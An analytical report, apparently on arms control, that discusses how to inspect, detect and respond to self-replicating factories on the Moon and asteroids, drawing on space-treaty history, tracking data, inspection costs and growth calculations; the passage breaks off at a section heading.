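| General-purpose manufacturing | The printers, furnaces and machine tools can make the parts of more printers, furnaces and machine tools | Repairs far from Earth |
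| Spare closure | The plant can make, or has in stock, far more of its own parts than the declared work requires | Insurance against breakdowns |
| Stored designs | The computers hold complete plans for every machine on the site | Maintenance manuals |

Spare closure would be the most revealing thing to check, because inspectors can calculate it. Suppose a 100-tonne plant can make 96 per cent of its own mass, so each copy needs 4 tonnes of chips, bearings and other parts from Earth. The cargo includes 12 tonnes of these parts, which the owner describes as spares. If 5 per cent of the imported parts wear out each year, the plant needs 0.2 tonnes of spares a year, and 12 tonnes would last 60 years. The same 12 tonnes would also be enough for three more plants. The inspector cannot prove what the owner intends, but can reasonably ask why the owner doesn't send about 2 tonnes now, enough for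 ten years, and leave the rest for a later flight.

The first of two hard problems is that lawful lunar industry would use almost all the equipment on the list. A company that wants to make rocket fuel on the Moon needs diggers and a refinery, and it needs a machine shop because it can't send for a repairman. Inspectors couldn't treat each item as evidence of a breach without stopping that industry, but they wouldn't prevent any breaches if they accepted every innocent explanation.

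An operator could also send the equipment separately, with a smelter one year, machine tools the next and robots the year after, and each cargo would look harmless. Several companies could unintentionally do the same if they later sold each other equipment on the Moon. Closure depends on all the equipment at a site, so the inspectorate would have to record everything that had landed there and judge each new cargo against that record. The Soviet proposal did not require such a record, because a weapon in one payload would have been a breach regardless of what else was in orbit.

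The second problem is software. Before launch, inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of a robot's programs, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code, and compare it with the approved version. But neither a matching fingerprint nor the absence of stored designs rules out a later update, and a robot run by a capable AI might be able to work out the designs for itself.

Inspectors could ask for a lock that accepts an update only if both the owner and the inspectorate approve it. But the owner would have built the lock, and the machines on site might be able to replace it. Limiting imported chips would be safer, because inspectors can confirm before launch, with some confidence, that a cargo holds no chip-making equipment and only a small stock of chips.

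### How many inspectors

Soviet officials thought launch sites were easy to police because there were few of them and nobody could hide one. There are more sites now, and they are much busier. If 2026 has 350 launches to orbit or beyond, a round number somewhat above the 2025 total, from 25 sites, and a basic check takes four people five days, the checks alone would take 7,000 person-days. That would require 35 inspectors, each working 200 days a year.

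The Soviet plan, however, required a team at every site all year, even those with few launches. Florida, with about 100 launches a year, would need a second team, because one team couldn't complete 100 five-day checks in a year. Cargoes bound for the Moon or beyond would need a more thorough inspection. This estimate assumes 20 such cargoes, each occupying ten specialists for 30 days.

| Task | Calculation | Inspectors |
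|---|---|---|
| A team of four always on duty at 25 sites | 25 × 4 × 365 ÷ 200 | 183 |
| A second team in Florida | 4 × 365 ÷ 200 | 7 |
| Detailed checks of 20 cargoes | 20 × 10 × 30 ÷ 200 | 30 |
| Total | | 220 |

At $300,000 for each inspector, including travel and support, the total is $66 million a year, roughly the list price of one Falcon 9 launch. Several of the assumptions could be wrong by a factor of two without making the inspectorate expensive. The harder problem might be finding 30 people who understand both smelters and robot software and whom rival governments all trust.

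Much heavier traffic would change how inspections are done more than what they cost. If Starship carried a million tons to orbit a year, as Musk promises, it would need 10,000 flights at 100 tons each, or about 27 a day. Basic checks would need 1,000 inspectors. If one flight in ten carried cargo for the Moon, detailed checks would need another 1,500. A company flying that often would not leave a payload at the launch site for five days. Inspectors would have to work at the factory, as they did at Votkinsk, and seal each container, which would stay closed until launch.

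The seals would matter even at today's launch rate, because an inspection does little good if anyone can alter the cargo afterwards. Opening Curiosity's drill-bit box and adding tardigrades to Beresheet were both late changes.

### Secrecy and managed access

Companies would object to showing foreign inspectors how their machines work. *Military Implications of an SPS*, a Space Studies Institute discussion of solar power satellites, raised the related objection that a treaty right to inspect every facility in space would allow unrestricted searches of private property. It proposed instead a system of resident inspectors that owners would agree to in advance. A launch licence could likewise require inspection, and a company that refused would not be allowed to launch.

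Governments already restrict foreigners' access to payloads. The United States, for example, has agreements with New Zealand and Brazil that limit local access to American rockets and spacecraft at launch sites there. An inspectorate would need an exception to such agreements, and American officials would want to know exactly what the inspectors could see.

*Managed access* is a compromise in which inspectors see only what the rule requires them to see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the host of a surprise inspection may cover equipment, put away papers and switch off computers, provided it makes every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. No state has ever asked for such an inspection, so these provisions remain untested. At Votkinsk, though, a simple form of managed access worked for years, because the Americans could check what left the plant without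 learning how workers made it.

How well inspection would work for replicators depends on what the rule forbids. If the rule limits imported parts, inspectors can weigh sealed boxes of chips, X-ray a few of them and look for chip-making equipment, without seeing a circuit design. A cap on closure, the share of itself a factory could make, would require far more intrusive inspection. To calculate that share, inspectors would have to understand every process in the factory, and those processes might be the company's most valuable secrets. This is another reason to prefer a rule about imports.

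Military payloads are harder to inspect. A spy satellite doesn't need a smelter, so an X-ray too blurred to reveal its cameras could in principle still rule out heavy mining equipment. Governments might prefer to exempt any payload that stays in orbit around the Earth. The exemption would be fairly safe as long as a seed weighs 12 or 100 tonnes. But Borgue and Hein's probe weighs less than 100 kilograms, and one that size could travel inside a large military satellite and leave for an asteroid later. To find it, inspectors would need to search military satellites, which governments are least willing to open.

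## Detecting violations after launch

If inspectors missed a replicator, or if there were no inspectors, other governments would have to find out from a distance whether a rocket had flown, what it carried and what the cargo was doing. They are good at detecting launches but much worse at identifying payloads, and nobody has yet had to monitor self-replicating machines.

### Seeing a launch

A large rocket's exhaust is visible in infrared from tens of thousands of kilometres away. According to Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, the United States watches for it with the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of missile-warning satellites in high orbits, and is now adding a larger number of satellites in lower orbits. Russia and China also have warning satellites, so a government could hardly hide a launch from its rivals.

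These sensors pick up the exhaust and not the payload, so once the engines stop, trackers need radar and telescopes. A radar signal spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back:

strength of echo ∝ apparent size / distance^4

An object at the Moon's distance returns a radar echo about 20 billion times weaker than it would at 1,000 kilometres. Telescopes do better at long range because they detect reflected sunlight, which weakens with the square of the distance from the object to the telescope. UNIDIR describes an American network of telescopes, with video sensors and computers, that tracks satellites this way.

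Trackers can routinely follow objects about 10 centimetres across in low orbit and about a metre across at 36,000 kilometres. Huber counts 44,964 catalogued objects in orbit, of which 16,946 are payloads. Some radars can detect much smaller objects. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) covers measurements by two of them, HUSIR and Goldstone, but these count fragments passing through a narrow beam and cannot track each one. In 2016, researchers who knew roughly which orbit to search used Goldstone and a large radio telescope to find India's lost Chandrayaan-1 probe, a cube 1.5 metres wide, orbiting the Moon.

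A small probe travelling beyond the Moon soon becomes too faint to detect. By a rough calculation, the Rubin Observatory, a large survey telescope in Chile, could detect a sunlit object a metre across in a single exposure only out to about three million kilometres. A probe leaving at three kilometres a second would reach that distance in under two weeks. Bigger objects stay visible for longer, but astronomers can mistake them for something else. In January 2025 the Minor Planet Center, which catalogues asteroids, announced Elon Musk's car, launched into space by SpaceX, as a new asteroid and withdrew the announcement within a day.

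Later departures would be harder to notice than the original launch. A probe the size of Borgue and Hein's could leave a larger satellite with a small electric engine, which produces far less heat than a rocket. The electromagnetic accelerator that SpaceX wants to build on the Moon would have no exhaust. If a lunar factory used one to send out copies of itself, missile-warning satellites would not help detect them.

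### The UN register

The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, requires states to give the United Nations the launch date and place, basic orbit and "general function" of each object they launch. They must do this "as soon as practicable" after launch, so the register provides no advance warning.

*Critical issues related to registration of space objects* (Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell, 2018) compares the register with tracking data and astronomers' observations. Of 7,113 payloads launched by the end of 2014, states had registered 94.6 per cent by July 2017. They registered most within a year or two of launch, but about 140 entries were at least ten years late, including one for a secret American satellite, USA 72, which took 24 years to register.

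Accidents and confusion caused far more of the gaps in the register than secrecy did. Jakhu and colleagues examined 326 satellites missing from the register and attributed 71 of the omissions to accident, as when the United States forgot to register any of its launches from September 2013. They attributed another 51 to confusion or disputes over who was responsible. They judged only 17 to be probably deliberate, including two Soviet weapons tests in 1966. Many of the remaining satellites belonged to states that registered their satellites late, irregularly or not at all.

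Compliance with satellite registration has fallen as launches have multiplied. *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), a study by UNOOSA, the UN office that keeps the register, reported that 15,550 of almost 17,000 satellites were registered, or about 92 per cent. In 2026 UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* put the share at roughly 85 per cent. Delay probably explains some of the fall. The United States submitted one batch of data on 29 September 2025, and the UN issued it on 23 December, according to the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration* (2025). In late February the batch was still on UNOOSA's list of submissions being processed.

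Vague entries are a more serious problem than missing ones. By 2018 no state had ever described a satellite as having a military function. The United States registered a photographic spy satellite as a spacecraft for practical uses "such as weather or communications", and Russia writes that its satellites carry out assignments for the Ministry of Defence. The registered orbits can also be misleading. For classified payloads, the United States normally gave an orbit that the satellite had occupied only briefly on the way up. The United Nations' *Registration data on space objects launched by the Russian Federation* (2025) lists Cosmos-2588 in an orbit that dips to 49 kilometres, where the air would bring any satellite down. The UN records what states submit and has no power to question it.

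A replicator's owner could comply with all of this by registering "equipment for lunar construction". It is also unclear whether the machines it builds would need their own entries. The convention covers objects launched into Earth orbit or beyond, and Jakhu and colleagues note that it does not settle whether this includes objects created later, when a spacecraft separates or breaks up. A robot built on the Moon fits that wording even less well, because nobody launched it.

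### Cosmos 2553

Russia launched Cosmos 2553 in February 2022 into a nearly circular orbit about 2,000 kilometres up, where radiation is intense and few satellites operate. Its defence ministry said the satellite would test new instruments under radiation. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025) reports that Russia also says the satellite belongs to a radar system for surveillance. American officials suspect it is a test platform for an anti-satellite weapon and may carry components of a nuclear one.

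The satellite's location is publicly known. According to Supercluster, observers tracking it reported in 2025 that it was tumbling, which suggested that Russia had lost control of it. But neither its orbit nor its tumbling shows what is inside. Tests of radar satellite electronics and of bomb parts would both need a harsh radiation environment.

In November 2026, the US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon (David 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). Days later, German media reported that Western officials expected Russia to launch one, called Sputnik-S, within weeks. Russia's embassy in Berlin called this "unfounded" (Cook 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, said he did not think there was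 evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit (Cole 2026, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*). Outsiders have no good way to choose between these accounts because the evidence behind the accusation is secret.

### Recognising a bomb in orbit

Physicists have begun to work on how to detect nuclear weapons in orbit. Soviet scientists once detected neutrons from a warhead aboard a cruiser from a helicopter 76 metres away, according to Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026). But an inspecting satellite would have to work from kilometres away, since a closer approach could look like an attack.

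Danagoulian, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would use the radiation already present in Cosmos 2553's orbit. Fast protons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field would strike the uranium in a thermonuclear weapon and knock out neutrons. The aluminium and plastics in an ordinary satellite release very few. A small satellite would carry two detector panels, each 30 centimetres square, and use the neutrons' path between the panels to reject those coming up from the atmosphere. The number it could expect to count is

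neutrons released per hour × hours × detector area / (4π × distance²) × share of arriving neutrons that the detector counts

If the weapon emits about 15 billion neutrons an hour, a detector 4 kilometres away that counts 0.4 per cent of the neutrons reaching it would be expected to count five in 7.2 days. The chance of counting none in that time is e^-5, or 0.7 per cent, so the detector would find the weapon more than 99 times in 100. Ten satellites carrying such detectors at a distance of one kilometre would need only about an hour. A distance of 4 kilometres is politically realistic, because Russian satellites have already come that close to American commercial ones without causing a serious crisis.

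Nature Asia's *A method for detecting nuclear weapons in space* (2026) describes this as a modelling study, and nobody has flown the detector. The main calculation also leaves out shielding. Twenty centimetres of polyethylene would let through only about 3 per cent of the neutrons, and the inspector would then need a panel about 1.6 by 1.7 metres. Such a shield would trap heat, which might make the weapon less reliable, but a determined state could probably find a compromise. The method needs an orbit with plenty of fast protons, so it would not work for most satellites.

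Huber considers a larger problem, finding a warhead hidden among the 7,852 Starlink satellites that SpaceX had in steady operation in March 2026. His inspectors would fire a beam of high-energy photons at each satellite and look for the neutrons released when uranium or plutonium splits. Checking the whole fleet within five years, with a 90 per cent chance of finding a single warhead, would take 69 inspecting satellites that fly alongside their targets. Checking a random tenth would take 17, but would have only a 37 per cent chance of exposing a state that had hidden five warheads. The beam would add less than 1 per cent to the radiation a satellite receives naturally in five years. The scheme needs the owner's consent, and the laser it relies on has not yet been built in a form that can fly.

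Both methods work because a nuclear weapon has to contain particular heavy elements. A replicator contains the same metals, plastics and silicon as any other machine, and no beam could reveal whether it can copy itself. An inspecting satellite could at most photograph the replicator's external equipment.

### Who does the watching

Two governments proposed shared monitoring during the Cold War. In May 1978 the French president suggested an International Satellite Monitoring Agency, which would have used satellites to check arms agreements and put the results "at the service of the international community". The General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to study the idea. Eighteen countries abstained, including the United States and the Soviet bloc. The United States called the agency "neither feasible nor desirable". It doubted that member states could agree on who controlled the data, and argued that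 interpreting satellite images often requires information from other sources. The Soviet Union objected to monitoring that was not tied to disarmament. When France sought to start making practical arrangements for the agency in 1982, the vote was 126 to 9, with the Soviet Union now against, according to *Peacekeeping Satellites*. The General Assembly dropped the subject after 1983.

Canada made a more modest proposal for a satellite that would inspect other satellites with visible, infrared and radar sensors. The government commissioned a study of the idea, Spar Aerospace's *PAXSAT 'A'* (1985). According to Dorn's *PAXSAT* (1987), the study concluded that countries other than the superpowers had the technology, and that such a craft could determine a satellite's type "with considerable certainty". It could have helped to check the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, but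 states had not agreed on a general ban on weapons in space, and Canada never built it.

The superpowers therefore kept to national technical means. A state that relies on its own sensors can conceal how good they are and choose which violations to reveal. It can also ignore a small breach by an ally, or one that would be awkward to prove. The American objection about interpretation was reasonable, but it also protected a monopoly on monitoring. Australia complained at the time that most states could not observe the nuclear weapons that threatened them and had to leave the checking to the states that owned the weapons.

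That monopoly is weaker now because astronomers and hobbyists publish their observations and private firms sell tracking data. These sources allowed Jakhu and colleagues to test the register. Governments that wanted to monitor replicators together could start by pooling such data, without creating an agency. They would still depend on a few powerful states for anything that required a large radar or a spacecraft near the Moon.

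### Looking for waste heat

Machines that dig, smelt and build use energy, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. If a factory radiates evenly in all directions, the heat that reaches each square metre at the Earth is

power / (4π × distance²)

One gigawatt, the output of a large power station, radiated from the Moon delivers about 5 × 10^-10 watts per square metre at Earth. An asteroid that orbits at three times Earth's distance from the Sun comes no closer to us than twice the distance between Earth and the Sun. A gigawatt radiated from there delivers about 9 × 10^-16 watts per square metre, some 600,000 times less.

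To relate heat to growth, suppose that a 100-tonne seed uses one megawatt and that its power use rises in proportion to its mass. After ten doublings, the system would have a mass of about 100,000 tonnes and use about a gigawatt.

On the Moon, the difficulty is distinguishing the factory's heat from that of the ground around it. The whole Moon absorbs and re-radiates about 10^16 watts of sunlight, ten million times the output of a gigawatt factory. An eight-metre telescope on Earth could at best distinguish patches of ground about 600 metres wide. Around noon, a square kilometre of lunar soil gives off about 1.2 gigawatts, so a gigawatt factory covering that area would nearly double the local heat output. During the two-week lunar night, the same soil gives off only about 6 megawatts, and the factory would give off more than 150 times as much. Even a one-megawatt seed would raise the night-time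 heat output of a 600-metre patch by about half.

This works only if the factory brings its own energy, for example from a nuclear reactor. By day, a solar-powered factory gives off about as much heat as the bare ground would have, and at night it may be idle. NASA's 1980 design, with its roof of solar cells, would be hard to find by heat alone. Telescopes on Earth also cannot see the Moon's far side or the floors of the dark polar craters where ice collects. An infrared instrument in lunar orbit could see both, and warm machinery would stand out clearly in those craters because they are among the coldest places in the solar system.

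Ordinary photographs would often be more useful than heat measurements. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed the paths that Apollo astronauts left in the dust, so a similar camera could follow strip-mining around a plant 120 metres wide. Observers could also detect copying by comparing the machinery at a site with the cargo that had landed there. If tracking accounted for 112 tonnes of landed equipment and the photographs showed four 100-tonne plants, the site must have made nearly 300 tonnes itself. The comparison would not show whether the site still needed chips from Earth. An operator could also hide machines under a roof or in a cave, but could not hide the heat from a reactor.

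A signal from the asteroid belt would be faint. WISE, a NASA telescope that surveyed the whole sky in 2010, could detect a room-temperature source delivering about 3 × 10^-16 watts per square metre by combining several exposures. A gigawatt factory in the belt would be only three times brighter than this limit, and combining exposures is harder for a moving object. NASA retired WISE in 2024 and does not plan to launch its successor, NEO Surveyor, until 2027. In about three hours, the James Webb Space Telescope can detect a source more than a thousand times fainter than the factory, but it observes only a tiny patch of sky at a time, so astronomers would need to know where to point it.

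They would also have to distinguish the factory from an asteroid. At that distance from the Sun, an asteroid three kilometres wide gives off about a gigawatt of heat, and the belt probably contains more than a million asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Temperature would help, because a room-temperature radiator emits several times more of its heat at a wavelength of 10 micrometres than a cold asteroid does. But engineers usually turn radiators edge-on to the Sun to keep them cool, and seen from the belt, the Earth is never more than about 20 degrees from the Sun. Even an honest operator's radiators would therefore send relatively little heat towards the Earth, and a dishonest operator could reduce it further.

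The table assumes a factory with its own power source, or with solar panels that spread well beyond the asteroid it is mining.

| Stage of growth | Heat | On the Moon | On an asteroid two astronomical units away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, 100 tonnes | 1 megawatt | Detectable at night, and in photographs from orbit | Hidden by the heat of any sizeable asteroid |
| 7 doublings, 12,800 tonnes | 128 megawatts | Obvious | Too faint for a survey like WISE |
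| 10 doublings, 102,400 tonnes | 1 gigawatt | Obvious | Near a survey's limit, and easy to mistake for a 3-kilometre asteroid |
| 14 doublings, 1.6 million tonnes | 16 gigawatts | Obvious | Detectable, and more than the natural heat of a 10-kilometre asteroid |

A government that kept a camera and an infrared sensor in lunar orbit could expect to notice a self-replicating factory on the Moon by the time it built its first or second copy, whatever its power source. In the asteroid belt, a system that doubled every year could grow for ten years or more before a survey detected it. The best chance of detecting it earlier would be in the first days after launch, while telescopes could still follow the probe.

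## Responding to a breach

If a camera in lunar orbit photographed a second factory where only one had landed, the factory's owner might say that the machines were ordinary equipment or that the agreement did not cover them. Other governments would then have to decide whether anyone had broken a rule and how to respond. Governments have faced similar decisions about space since 1967, usually over conduct that was dangerous or unwelcome but arguably legal.

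### The fractional orbital bomb

The Outer Space Treaty came into force on 10 October 1967. On 3 November Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a missile that would carry a nuclear warhead through part of an orbit. Time's *The Space Bomb* counted eleven Soviet attempts since September 1966 to bring a payload down within one orbit.

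An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 1,300 kilometres and falls along a path that radar operators can predict. According to *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967), the Soviet weapon would instead enter an orbit only about 160 kilometres up. A rocket engine would then slow it, usually before it had completed one orbit, and it would drop towards its target. It could avoid some American warning radars by flying too low for them to detect or by approaching from the south. Nobody could tell where it would land until the engine fired, about three minutes before impact. To gain these advantages, the Soviet Union accepted lower accuracy and a smaller warhead. McNamara thought the weapon would be useful mainly against bombers on the ground, which needed warning to take off.

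McNamara said the weapon did not violate Article IV's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, because this was "a fractional orbit, not a full orbit". Other officials disagreed with his reasoning. Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the White House space council, wrote the next day that the treaty does not mention full orbits, and that a spacecraft is in orbit once it is high and fast enough to circle the Earth. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, thought the treaty's authors had meant weapons that would circle overhead in peacetime. But he and Welsh agreed on a simpler defence of the tests, which was that there was no evidence any had carried a nuclear warhead, and the treaty does not ban testing a missile that could carry one.

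The tests were therefore lawful on either man's reading. The State Department went further, claiming in a cable to its embassies that even a live warhead would not break the treaty if it came down before completing an orbit, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the text. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit* attributes the administration's generous reading mainly to its need for Soviet help in finishing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that suspected a trading partner of launching a replicator might interpret the rules just as generously.

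The Soviet Union first deployed its fractional orbital missile in 1968, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*. By then, new American over-the-horizon radars were restoring about 15 minutes of warning. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, signed in 1979, prohibited fractional orbital missiles, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. The United States never ratified the treaty, but the Soviet Union retired the weapon in the early 1980s without ever putting a warhead in orbit. The explicit ban probably contributed to that decision, though the weapon had already lost much of its value.

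China tested a similar system in 2021, and experts still disagree about whether such weapons violate Article IV, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The treaty's parties hold no regular conference at which they could define "orbit". A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that such a conference could agree on definitions without amending the treaty. An agreement on replicators would need a regular conference even more, because engineers will keep designing machines that fall just short of what the agreement forbids.

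### Cosmos 954

The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada in January 1978. *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), from the Japanese space agency JAXA, reproduces Canada's statement of claim. The Soviet government had not warned Canada of the satellite's impending fall. On the day of the crash, Canadian officials asked urgently about the satellite's reactor. The Soviet ambassador replied that there could be only insignificant local pollution, and fuller answers came in March and May. Meanwhile, search teams found debris in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, including some fragments radioactive enough to kill.

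No treaty prohibited reactors in orbit, so launching the satellite was lawful. The Soviet Union was still liable under the Liability Convention, which holds a launching state liable for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault. Canada also argued that the debris had violated its sovereignty, but the two countries settled without resolving that point.

The search and clean-up cost Canada about 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed only 6 million, mostly for the extra costs of the operation, and received 3 million in April 1981, more than three years after the crash. *After the Fall*, a legal analysis of the case, notes that talks began almost a year after Canada's formal claim and that the settlement did not expressly acknowledge liability. The Soviet Union had resumed launching reactors in 1980, after adding a mechanism to eject the fuel so that it would burn up. The crash alone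 was sufficient reason for this redesign, though Canada's claim may also have encouraged it.

### Anti-satellite tests and the duty to consult

Four countries have destroyed their own satellites with missiles. The United States did so in 1985 at an altitude of 555 kilometres, according to Project Ploughshares (2025), a Canadian peace organisation. The later tests drew much more attention.

| Test | Altitude | Debris | Reaction |
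|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2007 | 865 km | About 2,850 trackable pieces still in orbit 15 years later | Wide protest |
| United States, 2008 | About 250 km | Mostly short-lived | Little protest |
| India, 2019 | About 285 km | Some pieces stayed up for over a year | Mild criticism |
| Russia, 2021 | 480 km | More than 1,500 trackable pieces | Wide condemnation |

No treaty forbids a state from destroying its own satellite with a non-nuclear missile. The legal dispute concerns the duties of due regard and prior consultation in Article IX. After Russia's test, the crew of the International Space Station, including Russians, had to shelter from the debris in their spacecraft. SIPRI argues that Russia violated Article IX by creating the debris and consulting nobody beforehand. Russia maintained that the test was lawful and caused no difficulties for other space activities.

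SIPRI has the better argument, at least about consultation, because a government that blows up a two-tonne satellite near a space station has good reason to expect interference. But nobody had the authority to rule on the dispute, because the treaty has no mechanism for settling disputes definitively, as the astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) write in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*.

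States have never formally used Article IX's consultation procedure, either by offering to consult before their own activities or by requesting consultation about another state's. In *The Paradox of Article IX and National Security Space Activities*, the space lawyer Michael Listner describes the missed opportunities. Japan asked China to confirm its 2007 anti-satellite test only after the test had taken place. Western intelligence agencies probably knew the test was coming, but their governments did not request consultation. In 2008 the United States announced well in advance that it planned to destroy one of its own satellites, and again no state requested consultation.

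Listner's explanation is that consultation exposes secrets on both sides. The state planning the activity would have to describe it, and a state that asked about it would reveal how much it knew. He suggests that decades of silence may have created an unwritten exemption for national security activities, though he admits this is speculative. If he is right, a government could try to claim the exemption for a self-replicating factory by calling it a security project.

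Publicity has had more effect. In 2007 the United Nations adopted guidelines against deliberately creating long-lived debris. China's known tests in 2013 and 2014 struck no satellites, and the United States and India chose low targets. Russia's test was a setback, but in April 2022 the United States pledged to carry out no more tests of this kind. That December the General Assembly called on every state to do the same, though China and Russia voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). As of September 2026, Russia's test was still the most recent of its kind.

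States have refrained from destructive anti-satellite tests for nearly five years without a binding rule, but they give up little by doing so. Debris endangers the tester's own satellites, and a military can practise by aiming at an empty point in space. The owner of a profitable replicator would have much more to lose by stopping.

### The 2024 veto and the weapons of 2026

In February 2024 the United States announced its finding that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. That programme was the reason for American suspicions about Cosmos 2553. In April the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Their draft also called on states not to develop such weapons and to accept the need for verification, according to Arab News' *Russia vetoes a UN resolution* (2024). Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia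 vetoed it.

The Russian ambassador called the vetoed draft a cover for a lack of interest in keeping all weapons out of space, Kuramitsu (2024) reports in *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty*. Russia and China had proposed an amendment to extend the draft to weapons of every kind, but it failed with seven votes on each side. Russia's own resolution failed by the same vote in May, according to UN News' *Second draft resolution on weapons-free outer space fails in Security Council*.

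Russia broke no law by vetoing the draft resolution, and it remains bound by the treaty. Developing a nuclear weapon for space also does not violate the treaty until someone puts the weapon there. The draft went further than the treaty on this point. Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, argued that Russia would not have vetoed the resolution if it did not intend to deploy the weapon. The veto is reasonable grounds for suspicion but weak proof, because Russia also wanted to promote its broader ban.

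The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but not against a permanent member that votes no. The United States, China and Russia all have vetoes, so the Council could not act against the countries best able to launch a replicator.

On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Secretary of the Air Force, admitted that the country had "on-orbit space control weapons" that could defend its forces, but refused to say what they were. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty permits them if they are not nuclear or otherwise capable of mass destruction. The treaty's preamble refers to using space for peaceful purposes, but Article IV requires this only on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

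Smith's *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (2026) reports that Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, thought Meink might mean jammers, which interfere with signals and make no debris. She worries that China and Russia will use his statement to portray the United States as the aggressor or to justify their own weapons. Lawful conduct can therefore weaken restraint almost as much as a violation would.

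The clearest breach of an arms control treaty discussed so far was the Soviet biological weapons programme, which took place on Earth. The Soviet Union hid the programme, whereas most of the conduct in space was public and the arguments were about what the rules meant.

### Which responses have worked

| Response | Use so far | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation under Article IX | Never formally | None |
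| Publicity and protest | Often, especially after the tests of 2007 and 2021 | Probably reduced destructive tests |
| Liability claim | Cosmos 954 | Half the claim, after three years |
| Sanctions | Apparently none in these cases, but some over rocket technology | Delay |
| Denial of launch or parts | Several commercial and export disputes | Strong when there is no other supplier |
| Interception | Only against a state's own satellites | Unknown against another state |

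Export disputes are the best guide to how sanctions and denial work. In 1992 the United States sanctioned India's space agency and the Russian company Glavkosmos over a contract for rocket engines and the technology to make them. Russia then agreed to sell finished engines but withhold the technology. India first flew its own engine of this type successfully in 2014. Denial delayed India by many years but did not stop it from developing the technology.

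Refusing to launch a customer's satellites can fail much sooner. In March 2022 Russia refused to launch 36 satellites for the British company OneWeb without political guarantees. OneWeb switched to Indian and American rockets and resumed launches in October. By contrast, only one regulator could grant Swarm the American radio licences it needed after the SpaceBEE launch.

Denying chips to a lunar factory would likewise work only if no other supplier stepped in and the factory could not make its own.

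### The cost of an 18-month delay

While governments argue, a replicating system keeps doubling. Suppose that 18 months pass between detecting a 100-tonne seed and acting against it.

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Mass when action begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8-fold | 283 tonnes |
| 6 months | 8-fold | 800 tonnes |
| 3 months | 64-fold | 6,400 tonnes |
| 1 month | 262,144-fold | 26 million tonnes |

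Monthly doubling is an extreme case. It is twelve times as fast as the trial value NASA's team chose in 1980, and shortages of energy or material might slow it. But a delay of 18 months is not especially long. McNamara's announcement came almost 14 months after the first of the Soviet tests, and the General Assembly voted against destructive tests nearly 13 months after Russia's, even though neither response required anyone to build a spacecraft and send it to the Moon.

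A limit on imported parts would make delay much less dangerous. A 100-tonne plant with enough imported parts for three copies of itself could grow to no more than 400 tonnes. It would reach that size in two months if it doubled monthly and in two years if it doubled yearly, but however late the response, the plant would grow no larger as long as it still needed those parts.

### Why compensation would not repair the damage

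The Liability Convention aims to restore the victim to the condition it would have been in without the damage. Canada could come close to that because the debris stayed where it fell and its radioactivity declined. Replicators, however, would multiply during the negotiations. In the 38 months between the crash and the settlement, a system that doubled yearly would have grown about ninefold, and the cost of removing it would probably have grown too.

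Once the machines had spread across many asteroids, no payment could restore the earlier situation, because nobody could find and remove them all. Some losses would be permanent even on the Moon. Scientists hope to learn the history of water in the solar system from the ice in the polar craters, and a factory that melted the ice would destroy that record.

Having to pay compensation might not deter a deliberate breach. If the owner had gained control of valuable resources, it could pay the claim out of the proceeds and keep the rest. Compensation is better suited to a small accident, such as one unauthorised plant that engineers could switch off.

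### When interception could work

A seed is easiest to intercept in flight, when it is a single object on a path that trackers can calculate. A trip to the Moon takes about four days, so an interceptor would have to be ready before the seed left. A trip to an asteroid would leave months to intercept the seed, but telescopes could lose track of a small probe in under two weeks.

The next opportunity to respond comes after landing and before the first copies start work. On the Moon, governments might have several months to act if the system doubled every year. In the asteroid belt, they would probably notice the breach too late.

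A partly successful attack gains little time. If it destroyed 99 per cent of the machines, the survivors would need only 6.6 doublings to restore the original number. That would take more than six years if they doubled yearly, but less than seven months if they doubled monthly. Survivors might also salvage chips and motors from the wreckage.

Nobody has shown that such an attack is practical. The United States destroyed a satellite in 2008, but the satellite was its own and in a predictable orbit, and the Moon is about 1,500 times farther away. Milder methods could come first. An owner who released the machines by accident would probably want to command them to stop. Jamming could cut off machines that relied on instructions from Earth, but it would not stop autonomous ones.

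An attack would also need a legal basis. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. A 1967 American legal memorandum, quoted in The Space Review, argued that a state with unresolved doubts about a suspected orbiting bomb could take "appropriate steps to protect itself". That argument is much weaker against a factory using up lunar ice, because the factory poses no imminent threat of attack. An agreement on replicators could provide a legal basis by having each party consent in advance to the disabling of any unauthorised replicator it had launched.

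### How preparing to intercept could start an arms race

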